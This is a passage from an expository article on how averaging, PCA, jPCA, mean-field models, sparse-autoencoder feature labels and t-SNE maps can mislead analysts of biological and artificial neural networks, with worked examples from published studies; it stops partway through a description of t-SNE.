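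The working neurons lie on a curve, but the mean of any two lies on the straight line between them, off the curve. Averaging is safe if the group is *convex*, meaning that the line between any two members stays inside the group. Whether a group is convex can depend on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the rule g1 × g2 = 1 becomes log g1 + log g2 = 0, which is a straight line, and averaging the logarithms and converting back gives (1, 1), a neuron that works. But picking the right scale requires knowing the rule, which is usually what the analyst is trying to find out. Averaging one neuron's activity over many trials carries the same risk.

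### One-spike neurons with a three-spike average

A neuron's membrane has several types of channel, each letting particular ions through. The *maximal conductance* of a type measures how easily current flows when all its channels are open. In 22 preparations of one identifiable crab neuron, three potassium conductances varied roughly three- to fourfold, even though such neurons fire in a consistent pattern. *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) tested the usual way to model such a neuron, which is to set every conductance to its measured mean.

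One test used 2,000 simulated neurons with random maximal conductances for five types of channel. The 164 that fired bursts of exactly one spike were treated as if they were measurements of the same neuron in different animals. A model with the mean conductances of these 164 fired three spikes per burst.

Considering the spread as well as the mean did not solve the problem. Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more models from within one standard deviation of the mean, taking covariances into account, and only 28% were one-spike bursters. That is more than the 8% among the original random models, but a researcher who adjusted the average model within its error bars would still usually end up with a model that wasn't a one-spike burster.

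A scatter plot of two of the conductances shows why the mean fails. A neuron needs a large sodium conductance to produce a second spike in a burst, and a large potassium conductance to reset the membrane before that spike. One-spike bursters therefore have a low value of at least one of the two, and on the plot they fill an L-shaped region along the axes. The mean lies between the arms of the L, outside that region. Separate histograms of the two conductances don't reveal the L, because each has a single peak. An experimenter has to measure both conductances in the same cell to see it.

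Averaging did work for the models with more than one spike per burst. For example, the mean of all the two-spike bursters was itself a two-spike burster. Golowasch and colleagues do not know how often averaging fails in real systems, but they suggest that some of modellers' fine-tuning may correct for failed averages rather than measurement errors.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Whole circuits can produce the same result in even more ways. In crabs and lobsters, a small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion generates the *pyloric rhythm*, in which three kinds of neuron burst in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of a three-neuron model of this circuit. They combined five or six versions of each neuron with five or six strengths for each of the seven synapses, from no connection to one that nearly determines the receiving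 neuron's voltage.

The neurons burst in the right order in 4,047,375 of these circuits (20%). A stricter test required 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, to lie within two standard deviations of the mean in recordings from 99 lobsters. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

These circuits had little else in common. All 150 combinations of neurons occurred among them, and six of the seven synapses covered every strength in the simulations. Prinz and colleagues also picked one successful circuit and found 633 that matched it to within 10% on all 15 features, and even in such narrow sets most of the synapses varied over the full range. A mean strength for one of these synapses would say almost nothing about any particular circuit. The exception was the synapse from the neuron called LP to the one called PY, which exceeded 3 nanosiemens (a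 unit of conductance) in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. "This synapse is weak" is therefore a sound summary, and it is also true of the real animal. (The model relies on prototypes itself, since its single PY neuron represents between five and eight real ones.)

As with the sea slugs, individuals that look alike in normal conditions can differ when something disturbs them. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, describes experiments in which every crab's pyloric rhythm looked normal at the usual laboratory temperature of 11 °C but broke down differently in each animal at high temperatures. Alonso and Marder (2019), in *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior*, compare six model neurons whose conductances differ by up to a factor of three. All six burst in much the same way, but they respond differently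 as one of their currents is gradually removed.

A few extra measurements can sometimes predict these differences. In 7,690 model circuits of two mutually inhibiting neurons, Onasch and Gjorgjieva found combinations of conductances that predict the response to a particular disturbance, even when the remaining conductances are unknown. An analyst who knows which disturbance matters could add the corresponding combination to the prototype.

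### Keeping many members instead of one

Another remedy is to keep an *ensemble*, a set of different models that all reproduce the observed behaviour, and report what holds across the set. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) used an optimisation algorithm to find 100 models of the pyloric circuit with normal rhythms and widely different conductances. Each model has 27 conductances inside its neurons and seven at its synapses. The researchers randomly changed either all the internal conductances or all the synaptic ones by up to a given percentage. They did this 1,000 times for each percentage and recorded how often the rhythm stayed normal.

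Some models tolerated much larger changes than others, but all 100 were more sensitive to changes inside the neurons than to changes at the synapses. Fournier and colleagues might have gotten the same result from a single average model, but they could not have known whether it was peculiar to that model. Their result still depends on assumptions that all 100 models share, including the channel equations and the treatment of each neuron as a single compartment without branches.

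An ensemble can also represent the variety within one circuit. In *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models* (2017), Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues simplified a detailed simulation of 31,346 cortical neurons by fitting a separate branchless model to each neuron. About one in five of the fits (6,412) did not meet the quality criteria, so the researchers replaced each of these with a randomly chosen successful model from the same class of neuron.

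Random substitution preserves the variety of the class much better than a mean would. But the neurons without a good fit may differ systematically from the rest. A neuron could be excluded for firing fewer than five spikes in the fitting data, so some nearly silent neurons probably received the model of a more active one. Rössert and colleagues still report that the simplified network agreed well overall with the detailed one.

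### One equation for thousands of neurons

A *mean-field model* goes furthest in the other direction and uses one equation for a whole population. In its simplest form, the equation is

T dν/dt = F(ν) − ν

where ν is the population's mean firing rate and T is a short time, typically between 5 and 50 milliseconds. The *transfer function* F gives the rate at which a typical neuron would settle if its input stayed constant. If F(ν) is above the current rate, the rate rises, and if it is below, the rate falls. Models of the cortex use one such equation for excitatory neurons and another for inhibitory ones, and each transfer function depends on both rates.

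*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reviews one family of these models and sets out its assumptions. The models assume that the neurons in a population are statistically alike and that, given the population's current activity, they fire independently of one another and at most once in each interval of length T. They also assume that the next state depends only on the present one, and that inputs change slowly enough for the neurons to keep up. These assumptions suit irregular, weakly synchronised activity but become doubtful when many neurons fire together.

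The simple equation also applies F to the mean activity, which is another case of averaging before applying a curved function. Suppose F(m) = m²/10 and the population's activity m is 5 spikes per second half of the time and 15 the other half. The mean activity is 10, and F(10) = 10. But F(5) = 2.5 and F(15) = 22.5, so the average response is 12.5. A *second-order* model corrects for this by tracking the variance c of the activity:

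T dν/dt = F(ν) − ν + ½ F″(ν) c

Here F″ measures how sharply F curves. In the example, F″ is 0.2 and c is 25, so the correction is 2.5, exactly the missing amount. *First-order* models leave this term out. The omission usually matters little in a large population, because c is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. But feedback within the population amplifies fluctuations. For a single population near a steady state, Bossard and colleagues derive that feedback of strength Δ multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − Δ²). The variance grows by a third at Δ = 0.5 and about tenfold at Δ = 0.95.

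While deriving these equations, Bossard and colleagues found that the original variance equation, which later second-order models reused, omits a term. For strong inhibitory feedback, with Δ = −0.9, the old formula gives one-twentieth of the corrected variance. The correction agrees with exact solutions of the underlying probability model, but nobody has yet tested whether it improves the match to simulated networks of individual neurons. First-order models are unaffected because they do not use the equation.

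Earlier researchers had compared a second-order model with the network it was meant to replace, a simulation of 10,000 neurons. The model reproduced the distribution of spontaneous activity fairly well, though it slightly overestimated firing rates and underestimated voltage fluctuations. It did not reproduce the quiet period of hundreds of milliseconds that follows a strong stimulus. This period occurs because real and simulated neurons adapt, becoming less excitable after intense firing, and the model's transfer function does not account for past activity. A later version added the population's average level of adaptation as a variable and reproduced the quiet period.

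Whole-brain models connect many of these populations. Bossard and colleagues look most closely at a model by Sacha and colleagues, which describes each of 68 cortical regions by its excitatory rate, inhibitory rate and level of adaptation. All regions have the same internal parameters and differ only in their connections. In brain recordings, the correlation between anatomical wiring and coordinated activity rises under the anaesthetic propofol and in non-REM sleep, but not under ketamine. The model reproduces this pattern, but the increases are larger than in the recordings.

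The model does not establish how propofol works. The propofol setting lengthens inhibition from 5 to 7 milliseconds but also strengthens adaptation sixfold, so the change in inhibition may not be responsible for the result. Other combinations of parameters could produce the same large-scale signal, just as very different circuits produce the pyloric rhythm.

The assumption that neurons in a population are alike is hard to relax by averaging over their differences. *Dynamical mean-field theory for a highly heterogeneous neural population* averages over random connection strengths without difficulty, but has trouble averaging over each neuron's own properties. A neuron keeps these properties over time, so averaging over them produces a term that ties its activity at each moment to its activity at every other moment. As a compromise, Bossard and colleagues suggest clustering neurons by their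 transfer functions and giving each cluster an equation. More clusters mean more parameters to estimate, so they would add them only where the differences change the behaviour under study.

### Describing a unit by its strongest responses

Interpretability researchers usually want a prototype in words. They often obtain features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to express a language model's activations as combinations of a few features chosen from thousands. To learn what a feature responds to, a researcher runs the language model on a large body of text, collects the passages where the feature is most active, and looks for a common theme. A second language model can read the passages and write a label for the feature.

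*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes how this can mislead. The sentences that most strongly activated a unit in BERT, an early language model, could suggest a clear concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. For instance, if a unit responded to both sport and dates, its strongest examples might all be about sport in a collection of news reports and all contain dates in an encyclopaedia. A label based on either dataset would fit the sentences the researcher had read but miss the other concept.

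Top-activating examples can also point to the wrong part of an input. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a feature labeled "Despair" that is most active at a patch of floor in the background of a picture. The researchers traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the scene. A transformer moves information between positions, so a feature can be active at one position because of content at another.

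A label's accuracy depends on what it has to predict. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to grade a proposed label against passages that activate the feature. The grader rates how consistent the passages are and how specific the label is, and marks whether each passage fits the label. Its instructions warn against vague labels such as "things" or "important words".

A high score on passages of this kind doesn't show that the label predicts when the feature will be active. Suppose a feature labeled "animals" responds only to cats and is active in 100 of 10,000 passages. The label fits all 100. But if another 900 passages mention other animals, the feature is active in only 10% of the passages that fit the label. Finding this error requires testing the label on passages where the feature is inactive.

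It is harder still to predict what a feature does to the model's output. Researchers commonly look for the features behind a behaviour by ranking them according to how closely their activity follows that behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that a higher rank need not mean a larger effect when the researcher intervenes. For a small intervention, the average effect is

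α = E[Δ · ∇F]

where Δ is the change in the activations, ∇F gives the sensitivity of the output to each of them, and E averages over prompts. A correlation between a feature and the output does not contain this sensitivity. If two features are always active together but later layers use only one of them, both correlate equally well with the output, yet removing the unused one changes nothing.

A feature may therefore need one label for what activates it and another for what it does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) looks for both in the model's weights. It compares the feature with the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network, and with the vectors that convert the network's final result into scores for the next token. Either comparison can be interpretable when the other is not, and the researchers check the resulting predictions by intervening on the feature.

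Even a label for a feature's effect can hide variation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction affects some prompts more than others, and sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect. The researchers therefore ask how similar a feature's effects are across contexts. If the effects differ, their average can mislead in the same way as the mean of a group whose members have opposite effects.

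### Checking a prototype

Plotting the members is the easiest check, and it was enough to reveal the L-shaped region of one-spike neurons. It becomes less practical as the number of properties grows. The 34 conductances of a pyloric model form 561 pairs, and some relationships among three or more properties don't appear in any two-way plot.

A more direct check is to run the prototype as if it were a member of the group. For simulated neurons, the researcher can build the average model and see how it fires. For a group of artificial units, the researcher can write the group's mean activity into every unit and measure how much the network's output changes. Replacing an attention head's queries and keys with the centres of their clusters is a similar test.

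A prototype that passes may still respond to a disturbance differently from the members, so the analyst should also disturb several members one at a time and report the range of results. If one member in ten behaves differently from the rest, a random sample of five will miss this minority 59% of the time, compared with about 4% for a sample of 30.

The equivalent for a feature is to sample its whole range of activity. If a feature is active on 1% of ten million tokens, it has 100,000 active cases, and a researcher who reads the 20 most active has seen 0.02% of them. It is better to divide the range into bands, read random passages from each, and include passages where the feature is inactive. If a unit can take negative values, the researcher also needs to read the most negative cases. Someone who has not seen the examples can then test the label by using it to predict how active the feature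 will be on new text, preferably from a different source.

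## Projecting activity onto a few directions

Projection replaces the activity of individual neurons with a few weighted sums, without first sorting the neurons into groups. The standard way to choose the weights is *principal component analysis* (PCA), which picks the directions along which the data vary most.

### From a table to a few curves

The analysis starts from a two-way table X of neurons by M time points.

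1. Subtract each neuron's mean from its row, so that every row averages zero.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C = X Xᵀ / M. Its entry C_ij is the covariance of neurons i and j, and its diagonal holds each neuron's variance.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions u_k of length 1 for which C u_k = λ_k u_k. The number λ_k is the variance of the data along u_k. The direction with the largest λ is the first principal component, the direction with the next largest is the second, and so on. All of them are at right angles to one another.
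4. Project the data onto the first few directions. The k-th curve is p_k(t) = Σ_i u_ki x_i(t), where u_ki is the weight of neuron i.
5. Divide λ_k by the sum of all the λs. The result is the share of the variance that the k-th principal component explains.

Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4. The first principal component weights them equally and has a variance of 9. The second weights them equally but with opposite signs and has a variance of 1. Keeping only the first component preserves 90% of the variance and in effect replaces each neuron's activity with the average of the two.

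Most software gets the same result from the *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which writes the centred table as a product, X = U S Vᵀ. The columns of U are the principal components, and the columns of V are the curves, scaled to length 1. S holds one singular value s_k per component, where λ_k = s_k² / M. The decomposition works on any table of numbers, including the queries and keys of an attention head.

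Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, applied PCA to 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The animals felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and reported which had the higher frequency. Six principal components explained 69% of the variance in the trial-averaged firing rates. A more traditional summary, two curves made by averaging the neurons tuned to the stimulus and those tuned to the decision, explained only 23%.

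Multiplying one neuron's firing rates by ten multiplies its variance by a hundred and can turn the first principal component towards that neuron. Analysts therefore often rescale each neuron's rates first, but different rescalings can produce different directions from the same recording.

### Variance is a poor guide to importance

PCA keeps the directions that reconstruct the data with the smallest squared error, regardless of how the system uses the activity. Suppose a network's activity consists of two independent signals, x with a variance of 99 and y with a variance of 1, both symmetric around zero, and the network answers "yes" whenever y is positive. The first principal component is x, so an analyst who keeps only that component retains 99% of the variance but loses y, and can predict the answer no better than chance.

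Real cases are usually less extreme, but the reaching data had a similar problem, because a 12-component approximation removed information about the hand along with the noise. In a neural network, later layers can multiply a small signal by large weights, so a direction with little variance at one layer can still have a large effect on the output.

Principal components can also mix signals that an experimenter wants to keep apart. In the vibration task, changes over time dominated the first few curves, and several of them combined information about the stimulus with information about the decision. Kobak and colleagues' remedy, *demixed PCA*, changes what the method has to reconstruct. To isolate the stimulus, they replace each data point with the average activity for its stimulus, which gives a table X_s, and minimise

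‖X_s − F D X‖²

where D contains the weights that read the signal out of the population and F contains the weights that rebuild the averages from it. Ordinary PCA uses the same weights for both jobs. Separating them lets the analyst choose a readout that ignores changes over time while still preserving how far apart the stimuli are. The price is that somebody has to supply the task variables, so the method can't separate out a signal that nobody thought to label.

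Requiring all directions to be at right angles causes a different error. Suppose two independent sources of equal variance drive a population along directions 60 degrees apart. The first principal component lies halfway between these directions and explains 75% of the variance, and the second is proportional to their difference, so neither corresponds to a source. Dyer and Kording illustrate how little of the data's structure the method uses with three datasets that share the same principal components: a single bell-shaped cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. Other methods, such as independent component analysis, don't require right angles, but they make their own assumptions.

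A minority of unusual data points can also determine the first principal component. If a fraction q of the points is shifted by a distance m, the variance along the shift grows by q(1 − q)m². Suppose the data have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and 15% of the points are shifted by 6 along the second axis. The variance along the second axis rises from 1 to about 5.6, so that axis becomes the first principal component and the original leading direction becomes the second. Li (2026), in *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean*, shows that the original directions are preserved under this kind of contamination when there are enough data, and uses an artificial shift of the mean to identify and remove the direction that the contamination adds.

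### Waves that no neuron produces

PCA can produce oscillating curves from neurons that don't oscillate. Suppose every neuron responds to an event with the same single bump of activity, z(t), but with its own strength a_i and a small time offset τ_i. For small offsets,

y_i(t) = a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

where z′ is the rate at which the bump rises or falls. Write **a** for the list of strengths and **b** for the list of products a_i τ_i. The whole population then follows

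**y**(t) ≈ **a** z(t) + **b** z′(t)

If **a** and **b** are at right angles, and the bump starts and ends at zero, the covariance matrix is approximately

C ≈ **a** **a**ᵀ ⟨z²⟩ + **b** **b**ᵀ ⟨z′²⟩

where the angle brackets denote averages over time. Its eigenvectors point along **a** and **b**. The first curve therefore looks like the bump and the second looks like its derivative, which goes up, crosses zero at the peak and goes down. Plotted against each other, the two curves trace a closed loop, although every neuron has merely risen and fallen once.

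The offsets needn't be large. If the bumps are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds and equal in strength, and their offsets have a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, the second direction has about 4.5% of the variance of the first. Further terms in the approximation add second and higher derivatives, which have more peaks and troughs, so the later curves look like waves of increasing frequency.

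Kobak and colleagues, who give this derivation, suspected the effect in their own results, where the second and third curves for the monkeys' decision closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading curve. Their neurons came from many recording sessions, and the timing of self-initiated responses inevitably varies between sessions by tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

Smoothness alone is enough to produce waves, even without a shared bump. Suppose that the covariance between the activity at times t and s depends only on how far apart they are, c(t − s). If one joins the ends of the recording to form a loop, any wave of frequency ω satisfies

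Σ_s c(t − s) e^{iωs} = ĉ(ω) e^{iωt}

where ĉ(ω) is the strength of that frequency in the data. The wave comes out as the same wave multiplied by a number, so it is an eigenvector of the time-by-time covariance matrix, and by the SVD these eigenvectors are the curves that PCA produces. Smooth activity has most of its strength at low frequencies. The first curves are therefore slow waves and the later ones faster waves, whatever the activity was about.

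Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, identified smoothness and shifts, both of which occur in most neural recordings, as causes of such false oscillations. In a commentary on that work, Dyer and Kording point out that PCA also turns ordinary photographs into wave patterns, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Very different datasets can thus have nearly the same principal components, so a familiar-looking wave reveals little about where it came from.

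False oscillations are recognisable because each principal component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) uses this pattern to defend its analysis of a network trained on nuclear physics data. The network learns a vector for each possible number of protons, and the first two principal components of these vectors separate even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness could not produce that split, because the split requires neighbouring numbers to have very different vectors. The defence is weaker for the periodic structure the paper also reports, unless the period matches something known about nuclei or about the network's predictions.

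### Rotations in motor cortex

A well-known dispute over a projection concerns what motor cortex does when a monkey reaches for a target. On one view, its neurons represent features of the movement, such as the hand's velocity. Churchland and colleagues (2012) proposed that the population instead works as a dynamical system, in which the current state determines how the activity changes next. In their account, preparation sets the starting state, and the activity then evolves from that state to produce the movement. Their main evidence was that population activity, projected onto suitable planes, rotated in the same direction for different reaches.

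They found these planes with a method called jPCA. It takes the trial-averaged firing rates for each version of the task, or *condition*, and by default subtracts each neuron's average over all conditions. Ordinary PCA then reduces the population to six dimensions. The last step fits an equation for the change in the six-dimensional state x from one moment to the next:

dx/dt = M x, with Mᵀ = −M

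The constraint on M forces the fitted motion to be a rotation. Because xᵀMx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀMᵀx, which the constraint makes equal to −xᵀMx. It must therefore be zero, so the velocity Mx is always at right angles to the position x, and the state circles the origin at a constant distance. The eigenvectors of M come in pairs, and each pair defines a plane of rotation. Since jPCA can describe only rotations, the informative result is how well it fits compared with an equation whose M is unconstrained.

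Churchland and colleagues reported that simulated neurons tuned to velocity produced only weak rotations. But the simulated neurons all had the same delay relative to the movement, whereas measured delays have a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (Michaels, Dann and Scherberger, 2016) added this variation by simulating 200 neurons during reaches in 13 directions, each with its own delay and a bell-shaped response tuned to velocity. The rotational equation now captured 79% as much of the change in activity as the unconstrained one, compared with 77% in recordings from motor cortex. jPCA therefore could not distinguish the two theories by this measure.

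To distinguish Churchland's theory from the velocity model, Michaels and colleagues tested whether the rotations depend on how neurons vary together from one reach to another. In Churchland's theory, all neurons share a starting state specific to each condition, so swapping conditions separately within each neuron should destroy the rotation. In the velocity model, each neuron has the same delay in every condition, so the swap should matter less. But swapping also disturbs the covariance between neurons, which PCA depends on. Michaels and colleagues therefore kept swapping pairs of conditions within neurons until the covariance matrix was again at least 95% similar to the original, then ran jPCA on the result.

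| Data | Share of rotation in fit | p-value against 1,000 matched shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity-tuned neurons with varied delays | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Simulated oscillators | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Recordings from motor cortex | 0.77 | < 0.001 |
| Recurrent network trained to reach | 0.74 | < 0.001 |

The recordings thus behaved like the dynamical models. The matching step was essential because a plain shuffle also destroyed the rotations in the velocity model, which would have made those rotations look like evidence of a dynamical system. The test generally needed more than 30 neurons and 8 conditions to detect the rotations in the recordings, and it would miss a real oscillator that started at the same phase for every reach.

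Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, were unconvinced. They reanalysed 218 neurons and 108 conditions from Churchland's data, sorted the neurons by when their average activity peaked, and found that the order stayed roughly the same across reaches. They then averaged the activity of the early-, middle- and late-peaking thirds of the population and plotted the three averages against one another, which produced a family of curved paths without any elaborate method.

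Lebedev and colleagues then simulated neurons that had nothing to do with movement. Each neuron produced one bump of activity of random height, slightly later than the neuron before it. jPCA returned circles as long as the sequence started at different times in different groups of conditions, and returned none when all neurons peaked together. They also used linear regression to fit the real data to arbitrary shapes, a circle and a figure of eight, and both fits carried over to conditions left out of the fitting. A fit that carries over in this way therefore doesn't show that motor cortex computes the fitted shape.

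Part of the disagreement arises because jPCA starts by subtracting the average activity across conditions. If activity follows nearly the same sequence in every condition, this leaves little shared structure, and jPCA returns noise even though the original activity follows an obvious curve. When Lebedev and colleagues skipped the subtraction, they got circles from Churchland's data even after shuffling the conditions. They argue that Michaels and colleagues mistook failures caused by the subtraction for an absence of rotation.

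That objection is less damaging than it sounds. Swapping conditions within a neuron doesn't change the size of its departures from its own average. It only breaks their alignment with the departures of other neurons. The dynamical theory predicts this alignment, so it is reasonable to test for it. Motor cortex neurons fire in a fairly consistent order, which is enough to produce rotations when the average is left in. This is compatible with the finding that differences between reaches are more coordinated across neurons than they are in the matched shuffles.

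The second finding still doesn't establish that there is an oscillator. A sequence of neural activity that starts early for some reaches and late for others also creates coordinated differences between conditions, and Lebedev and colleagues' simulations of this case produced circles. They add that jPCA would find rotations in neurons pooled from different monkeys, even though those neurons cannot form one dynamical system.

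A similar objection applies to the evidence for the older view. Michaels and colleagues fitted the usual velocity-tuning equation to their trained network. It explained an average of 63% of the variance in the units' activity, close to published results for real neurons. Yet the units had no stable preferred direction, and many changed their preference during a single reach. Both summaries can fit the same system well, so a good fit is not enough to choose between the mechanisms.

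### Random walks and the course of training

Researchers use PCA to plot how a neural network changes during training. They save its weights or outputs at regular intervals, treat each saved version as a point, and project the points onto the first two principal components. The path is often a smooth arc with a clear turning point, so it can look as if the network learned one thing and then another.

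A process with no stages at all can give the same picture. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step. When the space has many dimensions, random steps are almost at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two positions is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. The only structure left for PCA to find is the order of the positions. For a long walk of duration T, the k-th curve approaches

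p_k(t) ∝ cos(πkt / T)

and its variance is proportional to 1/k². Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the first principal component explains 6/π² of the variance, or about 61%, the second explains 15% and the third 7%. A two-dimensional plot that explains 76% of the variance may therefore show nothing but a random walk.

Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second curve is a quadratic function of the first, so the plot is a parabola that turns at the midpoint of the walk. Other pairs of principal components trace more elaborate loops called Lissajous curves. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that these curves appear and compares them with real training runs. In a linear image classifier and in ResNet-50, a much larger network, the distribution of variance over the principal components resembled that of a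 random walk with a steady drift.

The resemblance makes the arc and the high share of explained variance weak evidence about how the learning went. It doesn't make training random, since both networks presumably learned something. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a blog post about the effect, recalls an earlier analysis of training snapshots, whose author found the loops hard to explain, and a 1994 book on human genetics that reported periodic patterns from PCA. The same caution applies to plots of a transformer's residual stream from layer to layer, since each layer adds an update to the previous vector, much as a walk adds steps.

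Real stages can also produce an arc, so an arc doesn't always mean a random walk. Suppose a network's weights move in a straight line while it learns one skill, then turn 90 degrees and move the same distance at the same speed while it learns another. The first principal component points from the start of the path to its end and explains 80% of the variance. The second explains the other 20% and reaches its extreme at the corner, when the network switches skills.

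The position of the turning point helps a little in ruling out a random walk. A random walk with constant step size turns halfway through, so a turn after a fifth of the training would need another explanation. But training often uses smaller steps towards the end, which also moves a random walk's turning point. Independent evidence is better. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tracks transformers that learn to fit straight-line relationships from examples in their input. Turning points in its PCA plots suggest that the networks approach one solution and then move away from it. The researchers treat this as meaningful only because the error on inputs unlike the training data changes in a matching way.

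### What a neural manifold explains

Neuroscientists often find that the activity of hundreds of neurons stays close to a curve or surface with only a few dimensions, which they call a *neural manifold*. Such findings began to accumulate in the early 2000s in systems including the locust's sense of smell and the primate premotor and prefrontal cortex. More recent recordings from large numbers of mouse neurons seem to contradict them, because fully describing the responses required nearly all the neurons.

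*Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, 2026) argues that much of this conflict comes from using one word for different quantities. PCA estimates the *embedding dimensionality*, the number of straight directions needed to contain the activity. The *intrinsic dimensionality* is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface where the activity lies. A sheet of paper folded into a crane has an intrinsic dimensionality of two and an embedding dimensionality of three.

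In one recording of more than a hundred grid cells, which help a rat keep track of its location, PCA showed that the activity lay mostly within about six dimensions. A nonlinear method then showed that within those six dimensions the activity followed the surface of a torus, a doughnut shape on which two coordinates specify any position. The number of dimensions alone would not have revealed this shape.

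This distinction resolves some disputes over numbers, but researchers also disagree about whether a manifold explains a computation or merely describes its results. Sceptics can point out that a simple experiment limits how many dimensions an analysis can find. If an experiment has eight conditions and the analyst computes one average response for each, PCA can return at most seven principal components with any variance, however many neurons there are. Perich accepts that low dimensionality is probably expected in typical laboratory tasks, and notes that motor cortex activity has more dimensions when animals perform a wider range of movements. Lebedev and colleagues also object that a projection combines neurons from different stages of processing. The order in which areas and cell types become active might reveal how a signal travels through the circuit, but that order is hard to recover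 from a single point rotating in the projected space.

Supporters can reply that some manifolds have shapes the task doesn't dictate. The rats moved around a flat surface, so activity that simply copied their position would form a flat sheet, not a torus. Theorists had predicted the torus from models of the circuit before anyone observed it, and position on the torus accurately predicted where the animal was. The shape also limits what another brain area could read from these cells.

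The torus is better evidence about a mechanism than the rotations are, because it was specifically predicted before it was observed. But the activity might stay on the torus either because the neurons' connections hold it there or because their inputs never push it off. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by pushing the activity off the torus while keeping the inputs the same. If the connections hold it there, it should return. The torus accurately describes where the activity goes, but without such an experiment, its role in producing the behaviour remains a hypothesis.

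### Checking a projection

Running PCA on surrogate data that lack the structure in question shows how much of it can appear by chance. For example, suppose 100 neurons produce independent noise with a variance of 1 and are recorded at 400 time points. Every direction has the same true variance, yet the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix is about 2.25 and the smallest is about 0.25. (The formula is (1 ± √(N/M))² for N neurons and M time points.) An analyst who doesn't know this might mistake the leading directions for signals.

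The surrogates have to preserve the ordinary properties that could explain the result. Scrambling the time points of a smooth recording destroys the smoothness, so a few directions will capture more of the variance in the real data than in the surrogates even if the neurons have nothing in common. Sliding each neuron's row by a random amount in time, with the end wrapped around to the start, works better because it keeps each neuron's smoothness but breaks its alignment with the others. If these surrogates produce the same waves with similar shares of the variance, the waves are not evidence of coordination. For claims about whole populations, Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed surrogates that preserve correlations across times, neurons and conditions.

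For an oscillation, the analyst should also look at individual neurons, by plotting their activity or measuring its strength at each frequency. This surrogate can't be used to tell whether single neurons oscillate, because sliding a row doesn't remove a neuron's own rhythm.

Testing on held-out data exposes directions fitted to noise. The analyst computes the directions from half of the trials and measures how much variance they explain in the other half. This test doesn't expose false oscillations, because new data with the same smoothness and delays produce the same waves. A pattern can generalise without being a mechanism, as the figure of eight did when it carried over to new reaches.

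To find out whether the discarded directions matter, a researcher can try to predict the behaviour from them alone. In the network that responds to the sign of y, the discarded 1% of the variance predicts every answer. In a real system, a successful prediction shows that the discarded directions contain relevant information, though the system may not use it. In an artificial network, the researcher can test whether it is used by ablating those directions. If the output barely changes over a varied set of inputs, the projection kept what the network needs for those inputs. A large change shows that the percentage of variance explained was a poor measure of what the network needs.

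## Drawing high-dimensional data as a two-dimensional map

Plotting data on two principal components often makes different groups overlap. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) avoid this by placing each point individually instead of computing its coordinates as weighted sums. They move the points until each has roughly the same neighbours as in the original data. The result is usually a map of separate, coloured clusters. Much of the evidence about how accurate these maps are comes from single-cell genomics, where each point is a cell, often a neuron, and its coordinates are the activity levels of thousands of genes.

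### Why a flat map has to distort

Three points on a page can all be 1 apart if they form an equilateral triangle ABC. A fourth point that is 1 away from both A and B has to lie either at C or at C's mirror image across the line AB, which is 1.73 away from C. Four points on a page therefore can't all be equally far apart. The best compromise is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides.

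Placing n points at equal distances from one another requires n − 1 dimensions. On a two-dimensional map, the distortion grows with the number of points, because points kept a minimum distance apart take up an area proportional to their number. With 10,000 points, the largest distance must be more than 100 times the smallest.

High-dimensional data can come close to this extreme case. If points consist of independent noise in 2,000 dimensions, the standard deviation of the distances between them is less than 2% of the average distance. Any flat map of these points will show large differences in distance that the data do not contain.

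### From neighbours to positions

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, by Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), sets out the steps of t-SNE.

1. For each point i, compute its similarity to every other point j. The similarity follows a bell curve of width σ_i and is scaled so that the similarities of point i add up to one:

   p_j|i = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

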